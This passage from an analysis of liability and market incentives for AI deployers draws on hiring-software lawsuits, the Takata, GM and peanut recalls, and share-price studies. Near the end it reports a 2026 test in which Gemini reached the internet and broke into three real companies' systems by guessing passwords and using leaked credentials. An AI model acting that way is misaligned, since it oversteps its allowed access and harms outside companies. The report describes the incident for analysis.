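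The court went further in June 2026. Workday had argued that its liability under California's employment law should depend on its customers' liability. Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*, report that the judge disagreed and held that a company in Workday's position is directly liable for its own part in the hiring process. Neither ruling decided whether the software discriminated against anyone, because at this stage the judge assumes the plaintiffs' factual claims are true and decides only whether they would have a case.

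More than 15,000 people have joined the part of the lawsuit about age discrimination. In November 2026, Workday asked the judge to break up that group and to refuse to let other applicants sue as a class, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). Workday called itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". It argued that employers switch on and configure the features, and that recruiters decide whom to reject. A hearing will take place on March 9, 2027.

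Workday also argues that there is no evidence its AI ever scored most of the 15,000. The plaintiffs reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had enabled one of the features and from nearly 500 that hadn't. The software may have done no harm, or applicants may just be unable to tell from a rejection whether software was involved. The plaintiffs' expert didn't analyse age because the data they obtained doesn't include it. CDF Labor Law's *AI Hiring Litigation* (2026) describes another ruling, in which a magistrate judge had to settle who must hand over applicant data.

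Evidence is also a problem in *Emma Doe v. Google*, a lawsuit over a 13-year-old's use of Google's Gemini. Bot Mutiny reports that the complaint relies on a school's logs of her searches. Gemini's replies appear only where she pasted or repeated them, and the complaint accuses Google of suppressing the rest of the conversation.

Whether a court makes the provider or the deployer pay can matter even though the two can shift the cost between them through prices and contracts. Pommey (2026) shows that, within a firm, it matters who is liable when the people responsible for safety can't afford the penalty. The same problem could arise between companies. If a small deployer can't pay its victims and the provider isn't liable, neither company has to take the full harm into account.

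### Careful deployment of a harmful system

A deployer can take every reasonable precaution and still run a system that does more harm than good. Weil argues that negligence law does little to address this, because courts consider how carefully someone acted and rarely whether they should have acted at all. After a car accident, a court asks whether the driver was speeding, texting or drunk, but not whether the trip was worth the danger to other people or whether the driver needed such a large car.

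In the running example, the agent still causes an average of $10,000 of harm a year after the deployer buys the $8,000 safeguard. If courts accept the safeguard as proper care, the deployer owes nothing for the remaining harm. If the agent is worth $12,000 a year to the business after all costs except the safeguard, the deployer gains $4,000 a year by running it. Including the harm to others, the agent causes a net loss of $6,000 a year.

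Weil focuses mainly on the companies that develop advanced AI. Weil thinks a developer that does all the usual testing is unlikely to be liable for later misuse, even if its engineers knew that the safeguards would probably fail. Weil wants courts to apply strict liability to these companies, as they do to people who blast with dynamite or keep tigers.

Strict liability would make a company count the harm that remains after it has taken care. But it would weaken the incentive to take care for companies that can't pay damages. In the example, a deployer needs $16 million at stake before it buys the safeguard under strict liability, but only $8 million under negligence. Courts also might not extend strict liability to ordinary deployers, because a customer service agent is much less dangerous than dynamite.

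Some laws allow lawsuits without proof of negligence, so deployers in the areas they cover can't rely on having been careful. Mobley's claims, for example, rest on *disparate impact*, meaning that a hiring practice disadvantages a protected group. Plaintiffs making such claims don't have to prove that anyone was careless or intended to discriminate.

### The reward for going first

A company that deploys AI often benefits from launch, while the harm may appear years later and fall on somebody else. Mobley's lawsuit began in 2023, and by late 2026 the parties were still arguing about who could take part. By the time a court decides such a case, the manager who approved the system may have left the company.

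Friedman describes how competition makes this worse among leading AI developers. A company that moves money and computing power into safety may fall behind rivals that don't, so each has a reason to hurry even if all of them would prefer to slow down. Deployers face a milder version of the same pressure.

Suppose the AI support agent saves its deployer $10,000 a month. Delaying the launch by a month for testing could halve the chance of the $20 million harm over the two years the deployer expects to use the system. The delay would cost $10,000 and prevent $20,000 of expected harm, so it is worthwhile. But a deployer that bears 40% of the harm would avoid only $8,000 of expected losses by waiting, which is less than the delay costs, so it launches at once.

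Competition can lead a deployer to launch immediately even when it bears more of the harm. A deployer that bears 60% of the harm gains $12,000 from a delay that costs it $10,000, so it should wait. If a rival would take $5,000 of its profit in the meantime, the delay costs $15,000, and the deployer launches immediately. That $5,000 isn't a cost to society, because the rival gains what the deployer loses.

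Launching early can also benefit people outside the company. Customers may get faster answers, which they would go without during a month's delay. If that benefit is large enough, an early launch can be the right choice even after counting everyone's losses.

### Large companies with much to lose

A large bank or airline could easily pay $20 million. Lawyers also prefer to sue companies that can pay, and a well-known brand has a reputation to protect. The Texas evidence supports this objection. Large drillers' violations hardly changed when the law required cover, as one would expect if they already had enough to lose. The judgment-proof problem probably matters most for small deployers and start-ups.

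Even a large company can cause more harm than its assets can cover. Shavell's example is an electric utility with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant that could cause billions in damage. A company can also put a risky service into a subsidiary with few assets, and courts only sometimes make the parent company pay.

The deployer with ample assets in the example still expects to pay for only 40% of the harm, because nobody brings claims for the rest. Since the provider will reimburse very little, a large bank has good reason to test for failures that customers would notice and trace back to it, such as money missing from an account. It has much less reason to look for harm to people who never find out that an AI system affected them, such as job applicants whom the software ranked too low for a recruiter to see.

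## Product recalls in which buyers missed a supplier's hidden defect

Like companies that deploy AI, carmakers and food companies built other firms' parts and ingredients into their products and relied on the suppliers for much of what they knew about them. Some of those parts and ingredients had hidden defects that killed people. In three American cases, involving Takata's airbags, General Motors' ignition switch and the Peanut Corporation of America, investigators later obtained internal records that document who knew about the defect and when.

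### Takata's airbags

An airbag fills with gas from an inflator, a metal canister that holds a small explosive charge. The Japanese supplier Takata used ammonium nitrate as the charge. Moisture and temperature changes can degrade the compound over the years, and it may then burn so fast that the canister bursts and throws metal fragments into the car. The car's owner can't notice the degradation in ordinary driving, because an inflator normally fires only in a crash.

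Autoliv, a competing airbag supplier, noticed the danger in the late 1990s, after General Motors told it to match Takata's lower price or risk losing General Motors' business. Former Autoliv scientists said in Anchorage Daily News' *The quest to save a few dollars per air bag* (2016), a New York Times investigation, that they took Takata's airbags apart, found ammonium nitrate and refused to use it. They said a mock inflator of this kind destroyed the test fixture when they fired it.

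The scientists also understood that Autoliv had warned other carmakers. Autoliv declined to comment, and Honda, Mitsubishi and Toyota said they had found no relevant information from that period. A Honda spokesman said the industry didn't know in the late 1990s that such propellants were risky. That is hard to accept, because published studies had described ammonium nitrate's instability for decades. The consultancy Safety Research & Strategies adds in *Who Are the Victims of Takata’s Fraud?* that airbag makers' patents, including Takata's own, listed the dangers. By 2004 the carmakers' own consortium was asking for extra stability tests on ammonium nitrate inflators, but apparently nobody enforced the request.

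Takata's airbags were up to 30% cheaper, saving carmakers several dollars on each. Another supplier, TRW, also used ammonium nitrate for a few years, but it freeze-dried the compound, added a pressure valve and used better welds to keep moisture out. These precautions cost too much, and TRW stopped using the compound in 2006, so ammonium nitrate apparently saved money only when a company left the precautions out.

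Takata falsified its test results, so carmakers could not have found the defect by reading them. The company admitted giving customers false and manipulated data from 2000 to 2015, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Takata Corporation Pleads Guilty, Sentenced to Pay $1 Billion in Criminal Penalties*. One former engineer said that when inflators failed a leak test at a plant in Georgia, workers repeated the test until no helium remained to leak out, then gave the inflators new bar codes.

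The first known warning from a car on the road came in May 2004, when an airbag inflator burst in a Honda Accord in Alabama. Takata received photographs of the rupture a year later and concluded that it was an anomaly, according to the U.S. House of Representatives' *Takata Airbag Inflator Ruptures* (2015). Claims Journal (2018) reported on lawsuits alleging that GM employees had raised concerns about ruptures in 2003.

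Borris (2015), in *NHTSA's Historical Timeline of Events Regarding Takata Inflator Ruptures*, traces what happened next. (NHTSA, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, is the American car safety regulator.) Four more inflators burst in Hondas in 2007 and 2008. Takata blamed careless handling of the propellant during six weeks in 2000, so in November 2008 Honda recalled only the 3,940 cars with inflators from those weeks. In 2009 two inflators burst in cars outside that group, and one of the drivers died. Takata then blamed a particular press. NHTSA opened an inquiry and closed it after accepting the new explanation, but more inflators burst. By the end of 2011 Honda had expanded its recall six times, to more than a million vehicles.

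Each explanation accounted for the ruptures that Honda knew about and implied that nearly all other cars were safe. The real pattern emerged in 2014, after three car owners complained to NHTSA about ruptures that no recall covered. Takata confirmed them and disclosed three more. All six cars had always been in Florida or Puerto Rico, where it is hot and humid. NHTSA then pressed Takata to declare the defect nationwide, but Takata resisted until May 2015. A year later, NHTSA confirmed the cause and added an estimated 35 to 40 million inflators to the 28.8 million already under recall.

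The American recalls eventually covered about 67 million Takata airbags in vehicles from 19 manufacturers, according to NHTSA's *Takata Recall Spotlight*. The airbags have killed at least 28 people in the United States and injured more than 400, according to Claims Journal's *Honda, Toyota Recalling 1.6 Million Vehicles Over Takata Airbag Rupture Risk* (2026). Takata's sentence included $850 million for carmakers' recall costs. A saving of $5 on each of those 67 million airbags would have totaled $335 million.

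### General Motors' ignition switch

The ignition switch in the Chevrolet Cobalt, the Saturn Ion and several other small GM cars turned too easily. A driver's knee could knock the key out of the "Run" position while driving. The engine then stalled, the power steering and power brakes stopped working, and the airbags might not open in a crash.

The supplier of GM's switch did not hide the fault. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Verified Complaint* (2015) includes a statement of facts that GM accepted as true. GM had specified the force needed to turn the key, and in 2001 and early 2002 the supplier's tests of early versions repeatedly came back "Not OK". Correcting the switch would have raised costs and caused delay. The GM engineer in charge wrote that he was "tired of the switch from hell" and told the supplier to carry on.

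Some GM employees understood by 2001 that the airbags lose power when the ignition is off. The engineers who looked into the stalling in 2004 and 2005 didn't know this, so they overlooked the consequence of the weak ignition switch, according to *Testimony of Anton R. Valukas* (2014). GM had hired Valukas, a lawyer, to find out why the recall took so long. His report found that GM had treated the stalls as a matter of "customer convenience", as quoted in Jalopnik's *GM's Scathing Internal Inquiry Is A Tale Of Bureaucratic Incompetence*.

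Engineers who thought the stalls were harmless saw little reason to spend money on them. They rejected several fixes because, in words read out at a U.S. House of Representatives hearing, "tooling cost and piece prices are too high". One rejected fix, a change to the head of the key, would have prevented many of the stalls for less than a dollar a car, or less than $2 million for two million cars.

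Critics doubt that this was an innocent misunderstanding. Center for Auto Safety's *CAS Statement on GM Release of Valukas Report* points out that a court had ruled against GM in 1976 in a case that treated stalling on the road as a safety hazard. In 2005 a GM manager kept the word "stall" out of a bulletin to dealers to avoid NHTSA's attention. That manager must at least have suspected that the regulator would see the matter differently.

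Customers, journalists and GM test drivers reported stalls early on. In July 2004, a mother driving an Ion died in a crash in which the airbags failed to open. In June 2005, two GM safety executives found that a driver's knee could switch off a Cobalt. By April 2007, a police officer and a team at Indiana University had each linked the position of the ignition switch to the failed airbags in another fatal crash.

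GM's investigators took about five years longer, partly because an unchanged part number hid a design change. In April 2006 the engineer who had approved the weak ignition switch replaced it with a stronger one in new cars but kept the old number. Investigators could see that the airbag failures stopped with the 2008 models, but the company's parts records showed the same switch. In 2012 a group of GM employees visited a salvage yard and measured how easily the keys turned, using scales made for weighing fish. According to Valukas, an expert working for a plaintiff's lawyer took apart an old and a new switch the following year to compare them, and GM finally accepted that the part had changed.

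By law, GM had to report a safety defect within five working days of identifying it. Some of its staff knew by spring 2012 that the ignition switch could disable the airbags, but GM did not tell NHTSA until February 2014, about 20 months later. It recalled around 700,000 cars at first and more than 2 million by March. Before the recalls, only about 430 customers had received the small key insert that GM offered to people who complained.

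GM forfeited $900 million to the US government. A compensation fund attributed 124 deaths and 275 injuries to the switch and paid $594.5 million, according to CNNMoney (2015). GM had acknowledged only 15 deaths. Families of the dead received at least $1 million each, so the minimum payment for two deaths would have covered the rejected key change on two million cars.

### The Peanut Corporation of America

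The Peanut Corporation of America sold peanut products to food companies, which used them as ingredients. Some of these products contained salmonella, which a buyer can't see or taste. The supplier's own tests had found the bacteria at least a dozen times in 2007 and 2008, according to a congressional statement published by SooToday. CIDRAP's *Company officials silent as lawmakers air Salmonella outbreak* (2009) reported that the US Food and Drug Administration had determined that the company shipped products that tested positive.

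Kellogg, one of the buyers, relied on audits by a firm called AIB. The peanut company paid for the audits, and AIB rated the company's Georgia plant "superior" in both 2007 and 2008, according to press reports Marler collected in *Kellogg's Audits gave Peanut Corporation of America "an overall superior rating"*. Another buyer, King Nut, did no audit. Federal inspectors later found roaches and more rodent droppings than they could count at the peanut company's plants.

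Relying on these audits saved Kellogg the cost of sending its own inspectors. Federal law didn't require buyers to inspect their suppliers, or private inspectors to report their findings to the government, according to HeraldNet's *Food industry safety inspections challenged* (2009). Representative Bart Stupak, who led the hearing, saw an "obvious and inherent conflict of interest" in an auditor working for the company it inspects (Medical Xpress, 2009). AIB's president objected that another auditor had also given the plant a glowing report in 2008, according to Food Engineering's *AIB claims mass media left out important information* (2009). His point may be a fair defence of AIB, but it makes private audits in general look less reliable.

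Nestlé audited the company itself and rejected it as a supplier, as CIDRAP's *Lawmakers grill food companies over use of tainted ingredients* (2009) reported. Its inspectors found the Georgia plant "filthy", in a congressman's words, in 2002 and found pest problems at the Texas plant in 2006, according to Restaurant Business. Nestlé's findings became public only in 2009, when a House committee released them.

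Kellogg and the other buyers acted after people fell ill. By March 2009 the outbreak had sickened 691 people in 46 states and officials had linked it to nine deaths, according to *Congress Grills Food Manufacturers on Safety* (2009). Kellogg recalled more than 7 million cases of food at a cost of $65 million to $70 million, and Costco stopped accepting AIB's audits, Supermarket News reported. The Peanut Corporation went bankrupt, so it probably had little left to pay the people it had harmed.

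### What the cases have in common

| | Takata airbags | GM ignition switch | Peanut Corporation |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the buyer saved | Several dollars an airbag | Less than a dollar a car on one rejected fix | The cost of its own inspections |
| Early warning | Autoliv's analysis, late 1990s | Failed tests, 2001 | Nestlé's inspection, 2002 |
| First recall | November 2008 | February 2014 | Early 2009 |
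| Deaths | At least 28 in the US | 124, by the compensation fund's count | 9 |

A purchasing manager could quickly compare the prices of two airbags, but the propellant took years to degrade in Florida's summer heat. Peanut buyers knew the price but couldn't see the salmonella. At GM, everyone working on the stalls knew what the fixes would cost, but few understood how dangerous the stalls could be. Akerlof's "The Market for Lemons" assumes that buyers know some used cars are defective, whereas GM's engineers didn't think they had a safety problem.

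The buyers also tended to assume that someone else had checked. Carmakers wrote a specification for ammonium nitrate but left others to make sure that suppliers met it. Kellogg trusted AIB. At GM, the switch "passed through an astonishing number of committees" without an identifiable decision-maker, according to a passage from Valukas's report in NAFUSA's *Valukas Issues GM Internal Investigation Report* (2014). Most British financial firms also rely on their suppliers' assurances about AI systems. Anthropic's arrangement with Accenture, in which the provider pays its own evaluator, has the same weakness as the peanut audits, although payment alone doesn't show that an evaluator is lenient.

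In both the Takata and GM recalls, nobody connected the scattered failures in time. By October 2015 NHTSA knew of 121 ruptured Takata inflators, about one for every 240,000 inflators under recall by the following spring. At that rate, a carmaker with a few hundred thousand of them might have seen one rupture or none, and would have had no reason to suspect that climate played a part. GM had enough cases to see a pattern, but the evidence was split among its lawyers, engineers and complaint records.

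In all three cases, buyers took broad action only after people had died. Regulators helped but also made mistakes. NHTSA accepted Takata's explanation about the press in 2010, and it asked GM about the Cobalt's airbags in 2007 but didn't get a recall. In the GM case, a lawsuit uncovered what the company's own investigation had missed, because a plaintiff's lawyer had a reason to pay someone to compare two switches. One argument for liability, apart from deterrence, is that victims who can sue may find the defect, provided they know what harmed them and can get the evidence.

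### The defects nobody remembers

These cases are famous because they ended badly. When a buyer rejects a dangerous part, there is no recall or hearing, and usually no public record. Even if buyers caught 99 of every 100 dangerous parts, the one they missed could still produce a history like Takata's. Famous recalls therefore show how buyers miss defects, but they can't be used to estimate how often this happens.

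Nestlé's rejection of the Peanut Corporation is one of the few successes on record, and it became known only because other companies failed. The defect wasn't especially hard to find, since ordinary inspectors found the filth by visiting the plants. But Kellogg's decision was harder than it looks in hindsight, because it couldn't know in advance which supplier was dirty and would have had to inspect them all. Suppose that inspecting one supplier costs $20,000 a year and would reliably prevent a $65 million recall. The inspection is worth its cost to the buyer only if that supplier has more than a 1 in 3,250 chance each year of causing such a recall. Counting the harm to the people who fell ill would lower that threshold.

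Buyers can also learn to act earlier. In November 2026, Honda and Toyota recalled about 1.6 million more vehicles with Takata inflators that contain a drying agent. None of the inflators in these vehicles had burst, but the carmakers acted because tests and computer simulations by independent groups showed early signs of decay. Companies should respond to hidden risks this way, though these carmakers did so only after 28 deaths from a closely related part.

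### Recalling a car and withdrawing a model

A provider can repair a flawed AI model far more easily than a carmaker can repair its cars if the model is *hosted*, meaning it runs on the provider's computers and customers reach it over the internet. The provider changes it once, and every customer gets the new version. Carmakers have to find each owner and replace each part, and they are still recalling Takata inflators 18 years after Honda's first recall. Easy repairs should make a provider less reluctant to admit a flaw. But a bad change also reaches everybody at once, and even a good one may disrupt products that deployers have built around the old behaviour.

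None of this works for an *open-weight* model, one whose numerical parameters the provider publishes for anyone to download. Deployers run their own copies and often modify them. The provider can publish a corrected version and urge people to switch, but it can't change or delete the copies, and it may not know who has them, whereas carmakers can use registration records to find owners.

Identifying the defect may also be harder with AI. An inflator changes only through slow decay after it leaves the factory, and investigators can trace it to a plant and a production date, but they still needed about a decade to work out why Takata's inflators burst. A model's failure can depend on the wording of a request, the software connected to the model and what the deployer allows it to do, and nobody has mapped the situations in which a model is dangerous. Takata's defect also depended on its surroundings,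 but heat and humidity are easy to map, so Honda could limit its 2026 recall to cars from 14 states and territories.

A deployer that has kept its logs can run the same request through the same model thousands of times, which investigators can't do with a burst inflator. But the old version has to be available, and the deployer has to know which version it was using. A provider that updates a model without changing its name puts its customers in much the same position as GM's investigators, who compared failures across model years without knowing that the switch had changed.

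Withdrawing the model is often the wrong remedy, because the harm a flaw can do depends largely on how the model is used. If an AI support agent can be tricked into opening customers' accounts, its deployer can remove its access to them the same day. Withdrawing the model from everyone would also stop thousands of companies from using it to draft emails. Withdrawal makes more sense when a flaw is dangerous in most uses or when deployers can't contain it themselves.

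Under *Article 93* of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission may request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model "where necessary and appropriate". It can fine a provider that doesn't comply up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Unlike Honda, which relied on Takata's own tests, the Commission can evaluate a model itself, appoint independent experts and ask for access to the model, including its source code, according to a 2026 Commission regulation.

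According to JD Supra's *The EU AI Act*, only the Commission enforces the rules for general-purpose models, while national authorities handle most other cases under the Act. After a serious failure, officials would therefore have to work out whether the fault lay in the model or in what the deployer built around it. If the model were open-weight, even a successful recall request would only stop the provider from distributing more copies. Deployers could keep running their existing copies unless a national authority acted against their systems.

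## How strongly markets punish a harm once it is known

After a harm becomes public, a deployer's customers can leave, its lenders can charge more interest and its investors can sell their shares. A company that expects this has a reason to take precautions, even if no court or regulator ever gets involved.

How much a company should expect to lose in the market after a harm depends on how severely markets have punished past harms. Economists have measured this for product recalls, pollution, fraud and data breaches, and have begun to measure it for AI. Markets can punish a company severely when it deceives the people it does business with, but a company that harms outsiders seems to lose little beyond legal penalties and damages.

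### Measuring punishment with share prices

Most of the evidence comes from *event studies*, which estimate how much a piece of news changed a company's share price. Researchers predict the share's return around the day of the news from how it normally moves with the market, then subtract the prediction from the actual return to get the *abnormal return*. If the shares of a company worth $10 billion fall 3% on a day when the predicted fall was 1%, the abnormal return is −2%, and the news cost shareholders about $200 million.

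Researchers then subtract the costs they can identify. If fines, repairs and compensation account for $150 million of the loss, they attribute the other $50 million to lost reputation, meaning that investors expect customers, suppliers and lenders to treat the company less favourably. This figure also includes any cost the researchers overlook, so it can easily be too high.

### Product recalls

*The Impact of Product Recalls on the Wealth of Sellers* (Jarrell and Peltzman, 1985) applied this method to recalls of drugs and cars. It estimated that a company's value fell by about twelve times the direct costs of a recall, such as repairing or destroying the defective products. Competitors' shares fell too. A loss that large would give companies a strong reason to avoid recalls even if nobody could sue them.

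When Hoffer, Pruitt and Reilly (1988) re-examined the car recalls and corrected problems in the data, they found little evidence that shareholders had suffered significant losses.

*Product recalls and security prices* covers a much larger sample of 1,460 recalls that American agencies announced between 1990 and 2014. The companies' share prices fell significantly around the announcement, but the losses were not statistically significant over longer periods. The shares may have recovered, or other news may have made the loss impossible to detect. Rivals' shares rose briefly, whereas Jarrell and Peltzman had found that they fell.

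Whether a company's failure helps or hurts its rivals matters for safety. Companies that avoided the defect benefit if customers switch to them, but their precautions protect them less if customers lose trust in the whole product. For example, if several banks run AI support agents on the same model, a failure at one could frighten customers of all of them, including a bank that had paid for extra safeguards.

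### Harm to outsiders

*The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations* (Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly, 2005) examines companies that broke environmental rules. Its sample contained 478 violations between 1980 and 2000, according to a summary of the same title by the asset manager Mirova. The companies lost a significant amount of market value, about as much as their legal penalties, and those with larger penalties lost more. Investors seem to have expected the companies to lose little beyond the penalties themselves.

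The comparison has gaps, since the researchers could document fines for only 148 of the violations. But Brady, Evans and Wehrly (2019), in *Reputational penalties for environmental violations*, confirmed the result with the original data and repeated the study with more recent violations. Share prices fell less in the newer sample, and there was still no significant loss of reputation on average, though some companies may have suffered badly.

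Companies that deceive their investors fare much worse. *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books* examined companies that had published false accounts and attributed about two-thirds of their lost market value to damage to their reputations. That part of the loss was more than 7.5 times the legal penalty. In 1993, Jonathan Karpoff and John Lott found that reputational damage also made up most of the cost to companies accused of fraud, including fraud against customers.

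The likely explanation is that customers and investors can protect themselves by dealing with somebody else. People who live downstream of a polluting factory usually can't, because most of them never bought anything from it. The factory's customers still get the same product at the same price. Some may refuse to buy from a polluter on principle, but apparently too few to affect the average share price.

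Job applicants whom hiring software unfairly rejects are in a similar position, because the software company's customers are the employers. The applicants can complain publicly or sue, but the pollution studies suggest that investors react mainly to legal costs, so shareholders may lose almost nothing if nobody sues or fines the company.

### Data breaches

A data breach often harms the company's own customers, so one might expect a strong market reaction. *Reassessing the market impact of cyber incidents* (Marechal, Celeny and colleagues) examined incidents between 2012 and 2022. The usual method gave a median loss of $123 million per incident for companies listed in the United States, and $277 billion in total.

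However, the usual method overstates how certain such losses are. Share prices swing more than usual around bad news, and incidents that happen at about the same time don't provide independent evidence. Once Marechal and colleagues corrected for both problems, no statistically significant loss remained across the market. The estimated losses are no smaller after the corrections, but chance could have produced them. The $123 million is also about 600 times the typical cost of a breach in RAND's study, which would be surprising even for listed companies.

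Share prices also reveal little about how long customers stay angry. *Market Reactions to Material Cybersecurity Incidents* (2025) measures returns up to five trading days after a company reports an incident to the SEC, the American securities regulator. A business customer with two years left on its contract can't show its displeasure that quickly, so the share price reflects only investors' guess about what such customers will do.

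### How much punishment would be enough

In the running example, a harm has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening each year, and an $8,000 safeguard halves that chance. A deployer with ample assets expects to pay $8 million if the harm happens. The table adds different amounts of lost reputation to that bill.

| Lost reputation | Deployer's total loss | Yearly saving from the safeguard |
|---|---|---|
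| None | $8 million | $4,000 |
| Equal to the legal bill | $16 million | $8,000 |
| 7.5 times the legal bill | $68 million | $34,000 |

If investors and customers react as they did to pollution, the deployer still rejects the safeguard. The safeguard would just pay for itself if the deployer's reputational loss equaled its $8 million legal bill and customers always learned about the harm. If they learned about it only half the time, the reputational loss would have to be $16 million.

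Markets can also punish too much. If the deployer loses as much reputation as companies that falsified their accounts, it will pay even $12,000 for the safeguard, which prevents only $10,000 of harm. It might also refuse to use AI where the benefits to customers would exceed the risks.

The risk of losing its reputation and customers does little to deter a deployer that couldn't pay for the harm, because its owners can't lose more than the company is worth.

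### Whether markets make liability unnecessary

If markets punished dangerous products well enough, suing manufacturers over defective products would add little. Polinsky and Shavell (2010) made roughly this argument in *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability* and concluded that the case for such lawsuits is weak for many widely sold products.

Polinsky and Shavell doubt that the threat of lawsuits makes products much safer, because a company already loses sales if its products hurt consumers and often has to meet safety regulations as well. Lawsuits can also discourage people from buying risky products, because manufacturers add the expected damages to the price. But manufacturers add their legal costs too, which may put buyers off products that are worth having. Lawsuits do compensate victims, but many victims have insurance that would pay anyway, and getting a dollar to a victim takes more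 than a dollar in legal expenses on average.

The law professors Goldberg and Zipursky (2010) replied in the same journal that the evidence was too weak to show that liability adds so little safety. They also objected that Polinsky and Shavell had left out an important purpose of these lawsuits, which is to let injured people hold a company responsible for wronging them.

Customers can't punish a company for a defect they don't know about, so lawsuits can also strengthen market pressure by uncovering harm, as one did in the General Motors case.

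For deployed AI, the two sides may disagree less than they seem to. Polinsky and Shavell accept that liability may be desirable for products where market forces and regulation are weak. Market forces are weak when buyers can't tell which model fails less often, or when the victims aren't customers. Their argument against liability works better for frequent, visible mistakes. A full lawsuit over the Air Canada chatbot's wrong advice would have cost far more than the customer lost, and customers will complain to an airline that often misquotes its fares.

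### Share prices after AI incidents

In *Are companies better off with AI?*, Song, Deng and Wang (2024) examined 120 failures of AI services at listed companies. The failures lowered the companies' market value, especially at small companies and in more recent years. Inaccurate results had the largest effect, followed by problems with safety, privacy and fairness. This order is roughly what one would expect if investors care most about harm to customers. Customers notice when a service gives them wrong answers, while unfair treatment often harms people who aren't customers or who can't tell it happened.

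*How artificial intelligence incidents affect banks and financial services firms?* (2024) reports an average abnormal loss of 21.04%, but it covers only five American companies. One loss of 85% and four of 5% would give about the same average. The companies with incidents also had a higher risk of bankruptcy and weaker cash flow than others, and some may have been in trouble already. The average therefore does not reliably predict how much value the next bank with an AI failure would lose.

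The effect of AI news on a company's shares is also unusually hard to isolate, because the news can move the shares that researchers use for comparison. Brattle's *How Spillover Effects Can Skew AI Securities Class Actions* (2026) gives the example of the rival chipmakers Intel and AMD. If bad news about Intel lifts AMD's shares, it also lifts any industry index that includes AMD, so Intel's loss looks larger against that index. A deployer's loss could instead look too small. If investors learn that a model used throughout an industry is flawed, share prices across the industry may fall together, and comparing one company with the others would miss most of the loss.

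In their filings, American listed companies disclose the risks that matter to investors. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) matched 1,901 AI incidents to the filings of the companies that had provided or deployed the systems. The companies disclosed the relevant type of risk, before or after the incident, for 67% of system failures, such as errors and security flaws, but for only 2% of harms to society, such as disinformation or damage to news media.

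This difference resembles the one between fraud and pollution. Allmendinger and colleagues suggest that a harm gets into the filings when somebody can make the company pay for it. Fraud by outsiders fits this explanation. When criminals run deepfake advertisements on a platform, for example, the victims bear most of the loss. For 42% of fraud incidents, the companies never disclosed the relevant type of risk. But the researchers didn't observe what the harms cost the companies, so they can't tell whether the undisclosed ones cost nothing.

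Companies had told investors about the type of risk before 58% of the incidents in which they had only provided the AI system, but before 24% of those in which they had only deployed it. When a company had not disclosed a type of risk before an incident, it did so afterwards only 9% of the time. This suggests that most incidents did not cost companies enough to matter to investors. But five very large companies account for 76% of the incidents, and a loss that would ruin a start-up may be immaterial to Alphabet.

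Some companies did change their practices. The robotaxi company Cruise recalled the software in all 950 of its cars after an accident in October 2023. Meta shut down Facebook's face recognition eight months after a court approved a $650 million privacy settlement. Regulators, courts or the press had put pressure on these companies, so neither case shows that pressure from customers or investors alone would have been enough to change them.

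Allmendinger and colleagues also cite a study by Tianqi Jiang and coauthors, which found that share prices react less to an AI incident when the company had disclosed the risk beforehand. Investors may have already lowered the share price when they read the warning. If so, event studies of incidents miss that earlier part of the punishment.

### Punishment before any harm

Some evidence suggests that investors do react in advance. *The Social Risks of Generative AI* (Ceccarelli and Wang, 2026) examines how American companies' shares moved when OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. It excludes technology companies, so its results apply more to companies that might use AI than to those that develop it. It uses each company's ESG rating from before the release, a score for environmental, social and governance matters, to measure how well the company managed risks to customers, workers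 and the public.

Over roughly two weeks, the worst-rated fifth of companies had an average abnormal return of −2.9%, while the best-rated fifth gained about 1%. The ratings had a larger effect on companies more exposed to AI, and privacy and data security mattered most. Options that protect against a crash became more expensive for companies with weak ratings, but analysts didn't change their profit forecasts for these companies any more than for others. Ceccarelli and Wang conclude that investors had begun to demand a higher return for the risk of a rare AI disaster.

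A higher required return makes it more expensive for deployers to raise money, so a company that managed AI risks badly would face higher costs before anyone was hurt. The same pattern appeared in November 2023, when OpenAI's board removed its chief executive, Sam Altman, and investors had new reasons to worry about AI safety.

The explanation is plausible but hard to confirm, because anything else that hurt poorly rated companies in those two weeks could also have affected the result. A repetition a year later removes only some of that doubt. Over the next two years, a portfolio that bought poorly rated companies with high exposure to AI and bet against well-rated ones gained around 55%. Ceccarelli and Wang see this gain as the reward for bearing the risk, but it could also mean that investors had overreacted to ChatGPT and later corrected their mistake.

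Even if investors did price the risk, they priced only the companies' own losses and not the harm that other people bear.

### The incidents of 2026

On September 18, 2026, Google confirmed that its Gemini model had broken into three companies' systems during a test in May (Sabin, 2026, *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*). Irregular, an outside testing firm, was running a hacking exercise against a fictional company that shared a real company's name. The model wasn't supposed to have internet access but did. It guessed passwords to get into one company's systems and used credentials from a public repository to get into the other two. It stopped when it identified the companies as real.

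*Google's Gemini AI Hack Leaves GOOG Shares Unmoved* (Holloway, 2026) reported no reaction in the share price. But it appeared on the Saturday after Google's Friday announcement, when investors had had little or no time to trade on the news. *Google Says Gemini Hacked 3 Companies on Its Own* (Terzo, 2026) reported that investors and business customers were still trying to work out what the incident meant five days after the announcement. Neither article estimates an abnormal return or measures the market's reaction well.

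A proper event study might not find anything either. For a company worth $3 trillion, a $1 billion loss would lower the share price by about 0.03%, which is too little to distinguish from its ordinary movement. The company would still have good reason to spend money to avoid that loss, so a flat share price doesn't prove that it escaped punishment.

There are also good reasons to expect a mild reaction. The break-ins happened in a test, the model stopped on its own, and the companies it entered were not targeted for using Gemini. Worried customers couldn't easily punish Google by switching providers, because models from its main competitors, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, had been involved in similar incidents. Sabin described Google as one of the only AI companies that hadn't yet disclosed one.

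Late disclosure weakens the punishment further. Irregular told the AI companies about the problem in late July, but the public didn't learn about Gemini's break-ins until September, four months after they happened. In those four months, a business could sign a contract for Gemini without knowing about the break-ins.

Some AI companies have no public share price with which to measure the market's reaction to a harm. OpenAI and Anthropic were not listed when Allmendinger and colleagues collected their data, although OpenAI was linked to more incidents than any listed company except Alphabet. An event study of the state lawsuits against OpenAI therefore can't use OpenAI's own share price. It could use the share prices of OpenAI's business partners, but those also react to much other news.

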